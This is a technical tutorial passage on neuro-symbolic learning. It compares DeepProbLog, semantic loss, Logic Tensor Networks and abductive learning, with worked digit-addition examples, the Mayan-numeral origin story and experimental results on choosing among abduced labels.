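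Multiple-instance learning and learning from label proportions both involve groups of inputs, but each allows only one type of rule. In multiple-instance learning, the rule is "or". *A Convex Relaxation for Weakly Supervised Classifiers* (2012) formulates it so that every member of a negative group must be negative, while a member of a positive group may be either. In learning from label proportions, the rule is a count. A knowledge base can contain either of these rules, as well as others such as arithmetic, traffic law and the rules of Sudoku.

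### Adding up the candidates

The most direct way to train through the rules is to calculate how probable the observed outcome is according to the perception model, and then make it more probable. DeepProbLog, the programming language behind the addition task, works this way. For each part of the input, the perception model gives a probability $p_i(z_i)$ to each possible symbol. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole assignment, and adding up the candidates gives the probability of the outcome:

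$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z \in C(y)} \; \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i(z_i), \qquad L = -\log P(y \mid x).$$

Suppose two images add up to 2, and a half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The candidate (0, 2) has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, (1, 1) has 0.09 and (2, 0) has 0.02. The total is 0.41 and the loss is 0.89.

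The gradient with respect to the score of digit $k$ is now $p_k - r_k$, where $r_k$ is digit $k$'s share of the 0.41. With a symbol label, $r_k$ would be 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. For the first image, the shares of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. A training step therefore raises the score of 0, whose share is larger than its probability of 0.6, and lowers the other two. If the image shows a 1, the step goes in the wrong direction, and only other examples can correct it.

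Listing every candidate soon becomes impractical. If a car must stop for any of 20 hazards, the label "stop" has $2^{20} - 1$ candidates, more than a million. A much shorter calculation gives the same probability. It adds the probability that the first hazard is present, the probability that the first is absent and the second is present, and so on. With just a red light at 0.9 and a pedestrian at 0.2, this gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, the same as adding up the three candidates. *DeepProbLog* describes how the system finds such shortcuts automatically. The system rewrites the rules relevant to an example as a logical formula and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Each step of the circuit computes a probability and its derivatives, so the circuit also produces the gradient needed to train the network.

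To answer a new question, DeepProbLog chooses the outcome with the highest total probability. An outcome that no assignment can produce has probability zero, so DeepProbLog never predicts that two digits add up to 25. The predicted sum can still differ from the sum of the most likely digits. If both images have probability 0.4 of being a 0, and 0.3 each of being a 1 or a 2, the most likely digits are 0 and 0, but the most likely sum is 2.

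### A penalty for breaking the rules

The semantic loss uses the same kind of sum as an extra term in training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it for a network whose outputs are the probabilities $p_i$ that certain statements are true. For a constraint $\alpha$ on those statements, it is

$$L_{\text{sem}}(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{z \,\models\, \alpha} \;\; \prod_{i:\, z_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, z_i = 0} (1 - p_i),$$

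where the sum covers every assignment of true (1) and false (0) that satisfies the constraint. This is the negative logarithm of the probability of satisfying the constraint if we drew each statement at random with its predicted probability. The more probability the network gives to forbidden assignments, the larger the penalty.

Their simplest constraint was that an image belongs to exactly one class. The penalty is close to zero when any one output is near 1 and the rest are near 0, so it pushes the network towards confident predictions of a single class on unlabelled images. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, adding the penalty raised a plain network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%.

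Marconato and colleagues describe how to apply the penalty when only outcomes are labelled. The network predicts both the symbols and the outcome, and its training loss is

$$L = \ell(\hat{y}, y) + \mu \, L_{\text{sem}},$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the predicted outcome $\hat{y}$ and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. The constraint is that the symbols must lead to the observed outcome. In the example of two digits that add up to 2, the network gives probability 0.59 to forbidden pairs, so the penalty is $-\log(1 - 0.59) = 0.89$. This is the same number as DeepProbLog's loss, and it pushes the symbols in the same direction.

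Unlike the other method, the network with the semantic loss answers without using the rules after training, so it could label two images 4 and 5 and still predict a sum of 8. Xu and colleagues measured such violations in networks trained to find shortest paths in a small grid. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs on new grids that were valid paths between the right points from 7% to 70%, but the other 30% still broke the rule.

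### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks take a different approach, replacing true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the version by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, if two statements have truth values $a$ and $b$, then

$$\neg a = 1 - a, \quad a \wedge b = ab, \quad a \vee b = a + b - ab, \quad a \rightarrow b = 1 - a + ab .$$

"There exists" and "for all" become averages over the truth values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the individual cases:

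$$\exists: \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,q} \right)^{1/q}, \qquad \forall: \; 1 - \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^{q} \right)^{1/q}.$$

As the exponent $q$ grows, the first average approaches the largest truth value and the second approaches the smallest. The loss is 1 minus the truth value of the whole knowledge base. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) still uses these two averages, for data such as loan applications.

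In the addition task, the rule is that for every training pair there exist two digits that add up to the observed sum, one shown in the first image and the other in the second. For the pair that adds up to 2, the three candidates again have truth values of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.02. The truth value of "there exist two such digits" is then 0.14 if $q = 1$, 0.18 if $q = 2$ and 0.25 if $q = 6$.

A higher $q$ brings the formula closer to what "there exists" means. If the network were certain of the right digits, the candidates would have truth values 1, 0 and 0, and the rule ought to be completely true. Its truth is only 0.33 with $q = 1$, and 0.83 with $q = 6$. But a high $q$ also directs most of the training towards whichever candidate is already ahead, which at the start is a matter of chance. Badreddine and colleagues got poor results with $q = 2$ from the beginning and did best by raising $q$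 gradually from 1 to 6, though about one run in five still got stuck at the start. They reported the best ten of 15 runs for each method they tested, and on that basis Logic Tensor Networks roughly matched DeepProbLog's published accuracy.

Fuzzy truth also depends on how a rule is written. If $A$ has truth value 0.5, then "$A$ or $A$" has 0.75, although the two mean the same thing. The semantic loss avoids this problem because it gives logically equivalent constraints the same penalty. For comparison, Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of their exactly-one constraint. One had a truth value of 1 whatever the network predicted, and the other never fell below 0.99, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from.

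### Gradients, cost and obedience

All three methods send a gradient back through some form of reasoning. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss need only the final sum to be differentiable, so any kind of program can find the candidates. NeuroLog, for example, runs a reasoning program backwards to list every set of facts that would explain the label, compiles the list into a circuit and applies the semantic loss. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) builds on NeuroLog and uses it with rules that override one another in order of priority, which have no gradient of their own. Logic Tensor Networks, by contrast, have to translate the rules themselves into smooth functions.

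The exact sum can take a lot of computation because the problem is #P-complete in general, among the hardest counting problems, and some rules have no compact circuit. DeepProbLog also has to build its circuits from rules with variables, such as "images X and Y add up to Z". *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the semantic loss, in contrast, accepts only formulas without variables.

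Some rules have a structure that makes the sum quick to compute. To add up the probabilities for ten digits, a program can go through the images one at a time and track only the running total, which has at most 91 possible values, instead of listing all ten billion combinations. Chen and colleagues use this kind of method for 11 types of weak supervision. For rules without such structure, a common approximation is to keep only the $k$ most probable candidates. With $k = 2$, the example above drops (2, 0) and the loss rises only from 0.89 to 0.94. The approximation is riskier early in training, when the true candidate may not be among the top $k$.

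Logic Tensor Networks do not sum over complete assignments, so they can require much less computation when a short rule has a huge candidate set. They require no less in digit addition, where evaluating "there exist two digits" still means checking every candidate pair. Marconato and colleagues add that Logic Tensor Networks are more prone to getting stuck in poor solutions, and that for some rules the highest fuzzy truth value does not correspond to any true-or-false assignment that satisfies the rule.

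The fourth option, abductive learning, uses the rules to choose one candidate, usually one close to the network's current guess, and trains the network on it as if a person had supplied the labels. In the example, it would probably choose (0, 2) and train the network to classify the first image as a 0 and the second as a 2.

| Method | Must the reasoning be differentiable? | Main cost | Do answers obey the rules after training? |
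|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Only the sum over candidates | The sum, in training and in use | Yes |
| Semantic loss | Only the sum over candidates | The sum, in training only | Not always |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Yes, including the rules | Evaluating the fuzzy rules | Usually, unless the likeliest symbols already break a rule |
| Abductive learning | No | Searching for a candidate for each training example | Yes |

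Because the network learns from finished labels, the reasoning program can be an ordinary logic solver that does not compute gradients. Training on all the candidates, each weighted by its share of the total probability, also allows this, and Seibt and colleagues proved that it gives exactly the same gradient as DeepProbLog's loss. Choosing a single candidate discards those weights, so if the two images actually show a 1 and a 1, the network receives two wrong labels with no indication that they were uncertain.

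## How abductive learning works

Abductive learning is named after abduction, a type of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished from deduction and induction. Suppose we have a rule (cars stop at red lights), a case (the light is red) and a result (the car stops). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, and induction infers the rule from many cases and results. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result, so if we see the car stop, we infer that perhaps the light was red.

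Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, and a valid deduction remains valid whatever premises are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that new information can undermine an abductive conclusion even if all the earlier premises were true. For example, if we infer that a light was red because a car stopped, learning that a pedestrian was crossing gives us much less reason to think so.

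Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" to mean "inference to the best explanation", or accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Peirce, who coined the term, meant something weaker, the production of hypotheses for later testing, according to the Encyclopedia's supplement *Peirce on Abduction*. The usual definition in AI is also weaker than the philosophers'. In *Abduction*, Kakas calls it "deduction in reverse", where an explanation is any set of permitted facts that, together with the rules, implies the observation.

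The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be "the best of a bad lot". This can happen in abductive learning if the rules are incomplete, because the true explanation may not be among the candidates. In digit addition, the candidates always include the true pair, but the learner may still pick the wrong one.

### Abductive logic programming

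Abductive logic programming, which dates from the early 1990s, makes this definition exact enough for a computer. An abductive logic program has three parts:

- background knowledge $B$, a set of rules and facts
- abducibles $A$, the kinds of fact that the program may assume without proof
- integrity constraints $I$, which every explanation has to respect.

An explanation of an observation $O$ is a set $\Delta$ of abducible facts that meets three conditions, where $\models$ means "entails":

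$$B \cup \Delta \models O, \qquad B \cup \Delta \models I, \qquad B \cup \Delta \text{ is consistent.}$$

*Abductive Logic Programming*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of wet grass. The background knowledge is that grass is wet if it rained, that grass is wet if the sprinkler was on, and that the sun was shining. The program may assume rain or the sprinkler, and a constraint rules out rain while the sun is shining. Either assumption entails that the grass is wet, but only the sprinkler satisfies the constraint.

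The list of abducibles is there to keep explanations informative. Without it, as Kakas points out, an observation could explain itself, as in "the grass is wet because the grass is wet." The consistency condition is necessary because a contradiction entails everything, so it would pass the other two tests.

In digit addition, the background knowledge is the addition rule, the abducibles are statements such as "the first image shows a 4", and the constraint is that each image shows exactly one digit. The explanations of an observed sum are the digit pairs in its candidate set.

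A solver finds explanations by working backwards. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the observation and then tries to establish the rule's conditions, which may require further rules. When it reaches a condition it is allowed to assume, it makes the assumption and checks the constraints.

An explanation found in this way covers only the case at hand. To learn something more general, a system has to add a second step, induction. Kakas gives the example of three tired academics. Two are sad lecturers, and the third is a student who is not sad. The only rule is that people who are tired and poor are sad. Abduction concludes that the lecturers are poor and the student is not. Induction can then generalise from these conclusions to a new rule, that lecturers are poor.

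Abductive learning has the same two steps, except that it trains a perception model instead of performing induction. Abduction supplies symbols for particular images, and training generalises from them to new images. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, describe the first step as translating a label for the outcome into labels for the network. In an earlier proposal, *Abductive reasoning in neural-symbolic systems* (2007), neural networks computed the explanations, whereas abductive learning uses a logic program to compute them.

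### Bowditch and the Mayan numerals

Abductive learning was modelled on the way Charles P. Bowditch deciphered numbers that the Maya had carved as the heads of gods, which Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*. A tablet at Palenque, in Mexico, gives a count of days in five digits, followed by the date that the count leads to. The Maya counted in twenties, except that the third unit was 18 times the second, so the five digits stand for multiples of 144,000, 7,200, 360, 20 and 1 days.

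Bowditch could already read some of the heads, and he established that the first head in the count was the same as one in the date. He guessed from his experience of other Mayan calendars that it meant 9, but the dates he calculated did not fit. He then tried numbers with similar-looking heads until the count and the date agreed, at 1.18.5.4.0 and the day 1 Ahau 13 Mac.

We can repeat part of his check. The count comes to

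$$144{,}000 + 18 \times 7{,}200 + 5 \times 360 + 4 \times 20 = 275{,}480 \text{ days.}$$

Mayan day numbers repeat from 1 to 13, and the count starts at 4 on a mythical day of creation. Dividing 275,480 by 13 leaves a remainder of 10, and ten places after 4 is 1, which matches reading the repeated head in the date as 1. If that head meant 9 and the other digits stayed the same, the count would be 1,427,480 days, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 13. The day number would then have to be 6, but the head would give it as 9.

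Bowditch proposed readings by eye and tested them with arithmetic. When a reading failed, he changed only the heads he was unsure of, replacing them with numbers that looked similar. Abductive learning imitates this procedure and also retrains a network.

### The loop

Zhou (2019), in *Abductive learning*, set out the general framework, and Dai, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, built and tested a version of it. When the knowledge base is complete, as in digit addition, the algorithm is as follows:

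1. The perception model predicts the symbols in each training example.
2. A logic program checks whether these symbols and the rules entail the outcome label.
3. If they do not, a search procedure marks a few predictions as probably wrong and replaces them with blanks.
4. The logic program abduces symbols for the blanks, so that the outcome label follows.
5. The perception model trains on the revised symbols as if they were ordinary labels.
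6. The loop starts again with the updated model.

The loop ends when the model stops changing or its predictions agree with the knowledge base, according to *Abductive Learning* in the documentation for ABLkit, a software toolkit for the method.

Suppose the digits in two images add up to 9 and the model reads them as 4 and 8. Those readings sum to 12, so at least one is wrong. If the search procedure blanks the second reading, the logic program fills in a 5, and the second image becomes a training example of a 5. If it blanks the first, the first image becomes a training example of a 1. Both repairs satisfy the rule, so the choice of which reading to blank can determine whether the network trains on correct labels.

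Step 5 is ordinary supervised learning. If $\bar{z}_i$ stands for the revised symbols of example $i$ and $\ell$ for the usual loss, the new model is

$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i), \bar{z}_i\big).$$

No gradient passes through the logic program.

### Learning the rules as well

Dai and colleagues chose a task that is harder than digit addition because some of the rules are missing. Each training example is a row of images that spells out an equation in the symbols 0, 1, + and =. The equation is labelled as correct or incorrect, but the individual images have no labels. The background knowledge specifies that every equation has the form X + Y = Z and is calculated digit by digit from the right. It does not include the results of 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, because "+" stands for an unknown operation, such as binary addition or the logical operation "exclusive or", for which 1 +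 1 is 0.

The system therefore has to find both a perception model $f$ and a set of calculation rules $R$ such that

$$B \cup R \cup f(x) \models y \quad \text{for every training example } (x, y).$$

Abductive learning needs the symbols to work out the rules and the rules to correct the symbols. Dai and colleagues measure progress by consistency, the largest number of training examples that the symbols and rules can together account for. The system keeps the perception model fixed while it looks for the revisions and rules that make the most examples consistent. It then retrains the model on the revised symbols and repeats the process.

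The untrained network may read a five-symbol equation as [1,1,1,1,1]. This reading contains no plus or equals sign, so no calculation rules could make it a correct equation. Of the 15 ways to blank one or two of the five predictions, only [1,_,1,_,1] works, because a five-symbol equation must have a plus sign in second place and an equals sign in fourth. The logic program fills the blanks to give [1,+,1,=,1], using the same grammar rules that check whether a row of symbols is an equation. Since the label for this equation is "correct", the program also abduces the rule `op(1,1,[1])`, which means 1 + 1 = 1.

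The network now trains on these five labels. The labels for the plus and equals signs are certainly right, so the shortest equations help in the same way as sums of 0 and 18 do in digit addition. The three 1s are only the network's first guesses, and the picture may show 0 + 1 = 1.

The rule is also provisional. If the network reads another correct equation as 11 + 1 = 100, the logic program abduces that 1 + 1 = 10, and an integrity constraint forbids two results for the same sum. Unless the system revises one of the readings, it can explain only one of the two equations. More equations usually resolve the conflict, since the system chooses the readings and rules that make the most equations consistent.

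### Why the number of revisions has a limit

The search procedure could mark every prediction as wrong. Dai and colleagues point out that the logic program would then always find a consistent answer, but one unrelated to the images. It could label every correct five-symbol equation 1 + 1 = 1, and the network would learn to classify every digit as a 1.

The search would also become far too large. A row of 26 symbols has about 4.2 billion readings of the form X + Y = Z. Dai and colleagues therefore let the system revise at most a small number $M$ of predictions at a time. In the 2018 version, $M$ was two. The unrevised predictions tie the abduced labels to the images, much as the heads Bowditch could already read limited his guesses about the others.

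The limit makes the system depend on how good the perception model already is. An equation with more than two wrong predictions cannot be put right in one step. If errors are independent, the share of equations with at most two errors is:

| Symbol accuracy | 5 symbols | 8 symbols | 26 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 10% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 51% |

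A network whose predictions are still close to random can therefore learn something from five-symbol equations but almost nothing from long ones, so the 2018 system trained on easier equations before harder ones.

The system also needs a way to decide which predictions to blank, since an inconsistency doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Dai and colleagues used RACOS, a gradient-free optimisation program. It tries different sets of blanks, scores each by how many equations become consistent, and trains a classifier to tell good sets from bad ones. It then draws its next sets from the region the classifier labels as good.

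Checking the whole training set at once would take too long, so the system works on small batches. The 2018 version used 5 to 10 equations per batch. A small batch may not reveal all the rules. For instance, the equations 1 + 10 = 11 and 11 + 100 = 111 require only the rule 1 + 0 = 1. The 2019 system therefore keeps 50 rule sets from different batches. To judge a new equation, it checks the equation against each set and passes the 50 yes-or-no results to a second small network, which makes the final decision. This protects the system against a bad batch, but it also means the final answer may not follow from any single rule set.

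### The experiments of 2019

Dai and colleagues made two versions of the equation task, one with ordinary handwritten digits and signs and one that replaced the four symbols with characters chosen at random from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. The training set had 300 equations of each length from 5 to 26 symbols, or 6,600 in total. The test equations used different images. A second abductive learning system trained only on the 1,200 equations with 5 to 8 symbols.

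The team compared the abductive system with three neural networks for sequences: a bidirectional LSTM, a Transformer, and a Differentiable Neural Computer, which has a separate memory. All three used the same kind of image-reading network as the abductive system. The team ran every experiment ten times.

Both abductive systems were clearly more accurate than the rivals and learned the correct calculation rules. The rivals' accuracy fell quickly towards chance as the test equations grew longer, while the abductive systems lost much less accuracy. Training only on short equations made no significant difference. In the 2018 experiments, a system trained on equations of at most 8 symbols classified equations of up to 26 symbols with more than 80% accuracy. The network's accuracy on individual symbols also rose during training, although it received no symbol labels from people.

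The neural networks in these comparisons date from 2019 and were given less prior knowledge than the abductive systems. The abductive systems were given the form of an equation and the fact that calculation proceeds one digit at a time. A rule for a single column applies to a number of any length, so much of their advantage on long equations probably came from this knowledge. The experiment shows that abductive learning can use such knowledge to train a network on unlabelled images, but not that it uses the knowledge better than a system like DeepProbLog, which was not included in the comparison.

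Forty volunteers also tried a simplified version of the task, with the same kind of background knowledge and ten example equations of 5 to 14 symbols, five correct and five incorrect. They did about equally well with digits and with unfamiliar characters, but worse than the abductive systems on both. The volunteers said they had no trouble telling the symbols apart, and Dai and colleagues concluded that people are prone to mistakes when they check whether a set of rules is consistent. However, the volunteers' scores are not directly comparable with the systems' scores because each volunteer had only ten examples.

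Two further experiments tested whether the system could reuse the parts it had learned. In the first, the system started with a network that had already learned to read the digits and signs, and was given equations for "exclusive or". It reached about the same final accuracy as a system that started from nothing, but much sooner. In the second, the system started with the rules learned with the random characters and applied them to the ordinary digits. It again learned faster than a system without those rules. Reusing the network sped up learning more than reusing the rules did, which suggests that learning to read the symbols without labels was harder than learning the rules.

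The last experiment used chessboards ranging from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 squares. Handwritten digits represented the pieces, with 9 for a queen, 6 for a castle and 8 for a bishop. Each board's label recorded whether it was valid or had pieces in conflict, and the knowledge base contained the moves of the pieces. The team seems to have added this experiment after a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, objected to having only one demonstration of such a general method.

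| System | Accuracy on chessboards |
|---|---|
| Abductive learning with a Prolog program | 97.6% ± 0.8 |
| Abductive learning with CLP(FD), a constraint solver | 98.1% ± 0.6 |
| Abductive learning with Constraint Handling Rules | 97.9% ± 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% ± 1.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 51.3% ± 1.3 |

The three abductive systems differ only in their reasoning program, and their scores are too close to distinguish. The team could replace one program with another because the network receives only labels from them.

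### What the method needs

The main practical attraction of abductive learning is the freedom to choose the reasoning program. *Neural-Symbolic Integration* (2020), which presents the NeuroLog system, extends this freedom to symbolic components that do not use logic. In basic abductive learning, the perception model can also be any classifier that learns from labelled examples, not only a neural network.

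The reasoning program has to work backwards from an output to the inputs that would explain it. Thoma and colleagues require their symbolic component to do this as well as deduce outputs from inputs. A program that only runs forwards can work if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, as in digit addition.

Abductive learning also needs people to supply usable rules. *Enabling Abductive Learning to Exploit Knowledge Graph* (2023) notes that most systems of this kind assume a knowledge base designed for the task. Even in the equation experiments, where the system discovered the results of the sums, people had written the grammar of equations and the procedure for calculating digit by digit. Because those rules treat 0 and 1 alike, the system might still find calculation rules that fit if its network swapped the two throughout.

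The perception model also needs a starting point. Experiments on artificial data in *Abductive Learning with Ground Knowledge Base* (2021) showed that the model's initial accuracy is crucial. Dai and colleagues could start from an untrained network because their shortest equations reveal which symbols are the plus and equals signs. Other tasks may lack such clues. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), which uses abductive learning to predict the effects of altering genes, describes a general procedure that begins with a model already trained on labelled data and then revises its predictions on unlabelled data. Researchers have also improved how errors are found. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) cites Abductive Reflection, a method that learns to locate inconsistent predictions before the logic program repairs them.

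Starting with labelled examples requires some of the labelling work that weak supervision was meant to avoid, but it gives the symbols their intended names from the start, which the rules alone may not do.

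## Choosing among the labels that abduction allows

The rules often leave several explanations for an outcome, and the one that the system chooses becomes its training data. Suppose that two images add up to 8, and that the network gives the digits these probabilities, with practically nothing for any others:

| | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second image | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

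Its top guess, (3, 3), adds up to 6, so at least one reading is wrong. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, but only three have any noticeable probability:

| Candidate | Probability | Readings changed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 | 1 | about 0.55 |
| (5, 3) | 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 | 1 | about 0.43 |
| (8, 0) | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 2 | about 0.03 |

### Fewest changes or highest confidence

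The simplest rule is minimal revision, which picks the candidate that changes the fewest readings, that is, the one with the smallest Hamming distance from the network's guess. Here the rule gives a tie, because (3, 5) and (5, 3) each change one reading. The rule uses only the network's top guesses, so changing a reading with probability 0.55 counts the same as changing one with probability 0.99.

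Choosing by confidence breaks the tie. The system takes the candidate that the network considers most probable,

$$\bar z = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, C(y)} \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j(c_j),$$

which is (3, 5). The margin is thin, though. If the second image had probabilities of 0.62 for a 3 and 0.28 for a 5, the winner would be (5, 3), by 0.186 to 0.168. In a network that has barely started training, differences of this size are mostly noise.

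A wrong choice can also reinforce itself. If the images show a 5 and a 3 but the network trains on (3, 5), it is likely to be more confident of the same mistake in the next round. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* analyses this feedback mathematically. A suitable distance measure can also lower the risk of reasoning shortcuts, as Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

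### Comparing the images

Both rules depend on the network's output, which is least reliable at the start. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Abductive Learning by Similarity-based Consistency Optimization*, proposed looking at the images instead. Their method, ABLSim, prefers labels that put similar images in the same class and different images in different classes. For $n$ images, the score is

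$$S(\bar z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( D_i^{\text{other}} - D_i^{\text{same}} \right),$$

where $D_i^{\text{other}}$ is the average distance from image $i$ to the images with other labels, and $D_i^{\text{same}}$ is its average distance to the other images with the same label. The distances are between the images' representations inside a network, which can learn useful representations without any labels.

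Similarity can't separate (3, 5) from (5, 3) with a single pair of images, because both labellings put the two images in different classes. ABLSim therefore labels several examples together. Suppose a second pair adds up to 14, and we read it as (9, 5). Its second image is at a distance of 0.2 from the first image of the original pair, and every other distance among the four images is 0.9. When an image shares its label with no other, its missing $D_i^{\text{same}}$ is replaced by the average of the other images' values. Labelling the original pair (5, 3) then scores 0.70, while (3, 5) scores −0.15, so similarity favours (5, 3), the opposite of the choice made by confidence.

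The similarity score does not determine which labels are correct, however. Reading the two pairs as (6, 2) and (8, 6) also gives the two similar images the same label and the others different labels, so it scores 0.70 as well. As with the unnamed codes of vector quantisation, similarity can group images, but other information is needed to identify which group contains the fives. More examples with different sums can rule out some of the alternatives, and Huang and colleagues also combine the similarity score with the network's confidence.

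Labelling examples together multiplies the number of possible labellings. Two digits can add up to 8 in nine ways and to 14 in five, so one pair of each kind has 45 combined labellings. Ten pairs that each add up to 8 have $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. ABLSim uses beam search, which adds one example at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring partial labellings. The search is fast, but it can discard the correct labelling if that labelling scores poorly at first.

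Huang and colleagues tested the method on digit addition and on formulas, where the outcome label is the value of a row of handwritten digits and operators. Harder versions replaced the digits with photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so pictures of dogs, for example, could stand for 9. The main competing method was NGS, which also revises the network's readings but samples its revisions according to the network's probabilities.

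On addition with photographs, ABLSim and a carefully tuned NGS were nearly equal, at 88.9% and 88.7% symbol accuracy. On formulas with photographs, ABLSim reached 88.4% and NGS 66.0%. ABLSim passed 85% on that task in about two hours, while NGS did not do so within the ten-hour limit. On addition with ordinary handwritten digits, ABLSim needed 42 seconds and NGS 46. Overall, similarity helped most when the images were hard to recognise and the rules were more complicated.

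### Training on every candidate

The system can also avoid choosing. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguity-Aware Abductive Learning*, introduced A3BL, which trains on all the candidates at once and gives each a weight equal to its share of their total probability:

$$w_c = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c' \in C(y)} P(c' \mid x)} .$$

Adding up the weights of the candidates that assign digit $k$ to image $j$ gives a soft label $q_j(k)$. In the example, the label for the first image is about 55% a 3, 43% a 5 and 3% an 8, and the label for the second is 55% a 5, 43% a 3 and 3% a 0. The network then trains on the loss

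$$L = - \sum_j \sum_k q_j(k) \log p_j(k),$$

with the soft labels held constant.

Suppose again that the images show a 5 and a 3. Training on (3, 5) alone pushes the probability of the correct digit towards zero in both images. The soft labels correctly raise the probability of a 5 in the first image from 0.30 towards 0.43, but wrongly lower the probability of a 3 in the second from 0.55 towards 0.43. Both candidates keep some weight, so if the network gets better at recognising fives from other examples, the weight shifts towards (5, 3) the next time this pair of images comes up.

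To save time, He and colleagues approximated the exact weights using only the 32 most probable candidates. They also sharpened the weights with a temperature of 0.3. If we apply that temperature in the usual way, by raising each probability to the power 1/0.3 before normalising, the weights for (3, 5) and (5, 3) become 0.69 and 0.31. With a temperature close to zero, the method would again choose the most probable candidate.

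They compared the selection rules on sums of numbers with one to four digits, with CIFAR-10 photographs representing the digits. They ran each setting five times. The comparison included DeepStochLog, a faster relative of DeepProbLog. The table gives symbol accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 31.8 ± 15.7 | 20.7 ± 3.9 | 17.3 ± 2.2 | 13.0 ± 2.6 |
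| Highest confidence | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 62.9 ± 25.7 | 58.3 ± 30.2 | 62.5 ± 26.2 |
| All candidates, weighted | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 72.6 ± 1.2 |
| DeepStochLog | 66.3 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.5 | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 1.3 |

Weighting was the most accurate method in every column and took little extra time. Five passes through the training data took about 14 minutes for one-digit numbers with either a single candidate or all of them. For four-digit numbers, they took 64 minutes with a single candidate and 69 minutes with all of them.

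The large standard deviations for confidence come from runs that fail altogether. On one-digit sums of MNIST digits, confidence averaged 79.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 41.4 points. Four runs at about 98% and one at about 5% would produce those figures. An accuracy of 5% is worse than guessing among ten digits, so the network in such a run has learned consistent wrong names for the digits. In the worst run using confidence, He and colleagues found that the network's answers fitted the rules better as training went on, while its symbol accuracy could get worse. The network read 74% of the images that stood for 0 as a 2, and 56% of those that stood for 2 as a 0.

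The ranking of the rules varies by task. On sums of MNIST digits with up to three digits per number, choosing the fewest changes reached 98.5% or more and easily beat confidence. On formulas with photographs, where an example has about 39 candidates on average, weighting scored 78.9%, barely above confidence at 78.5%.

Weighting also had a smaller advantage in a later comparison. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, repeated the sums of photographs with a smaller network, and their confidence rule was stable, scoring between 70% and 75% at every length, at most about two points behind weighting. On hexadecimal numbers, which need 16 symbols, weighting reached only 22.5% on one-digit sums, against 60.9% for confidence. The collapses that He and colleagues saw seem to depend on the network and the training schedule as well as the selection rule.

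### Hard and soft expectation-maximisation

Both approaches are versions of expectation-maximisation (EM), a 1977 method for fitting a model when some of the variables are hidden. Here the hidden variables are the symbols. The expectation step uses the current model to calculate the probability of each value of the hidden variables, given the observations. The maximisation step improves the model, using those probabilities as data. The two steps alternate.

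He and colleagues proved that A3BL follows this pattern. The aim is to raise the log of the total probability of the candidates. For any weights $w_c$ that are positive and add up to 1,

$$\log \sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_{c} w_c \log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{w_c} ,$$

and the two sides are equal when the weights are the candidates' shares of the total. The expectation step sets the weights to those shares. The maximisation step then adjusts the network to raise the right-hand side, which pushes up the left-hand side too.

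In the example, the candidates' total probability is 0.385, whose logarithm is −0.95. With the weights 0.55, 0.43 and 0.03, the right-hand side is also −0.95. Putting all the weight on (3, 5) gives $\log 0.21 = -1.56$, so a system that trains on this candidate alone improves a looser bound. Training this way is hard EM, and choosing by confidence closely resembles it. Minimal revision resembles it less because it ignores the probabilities.

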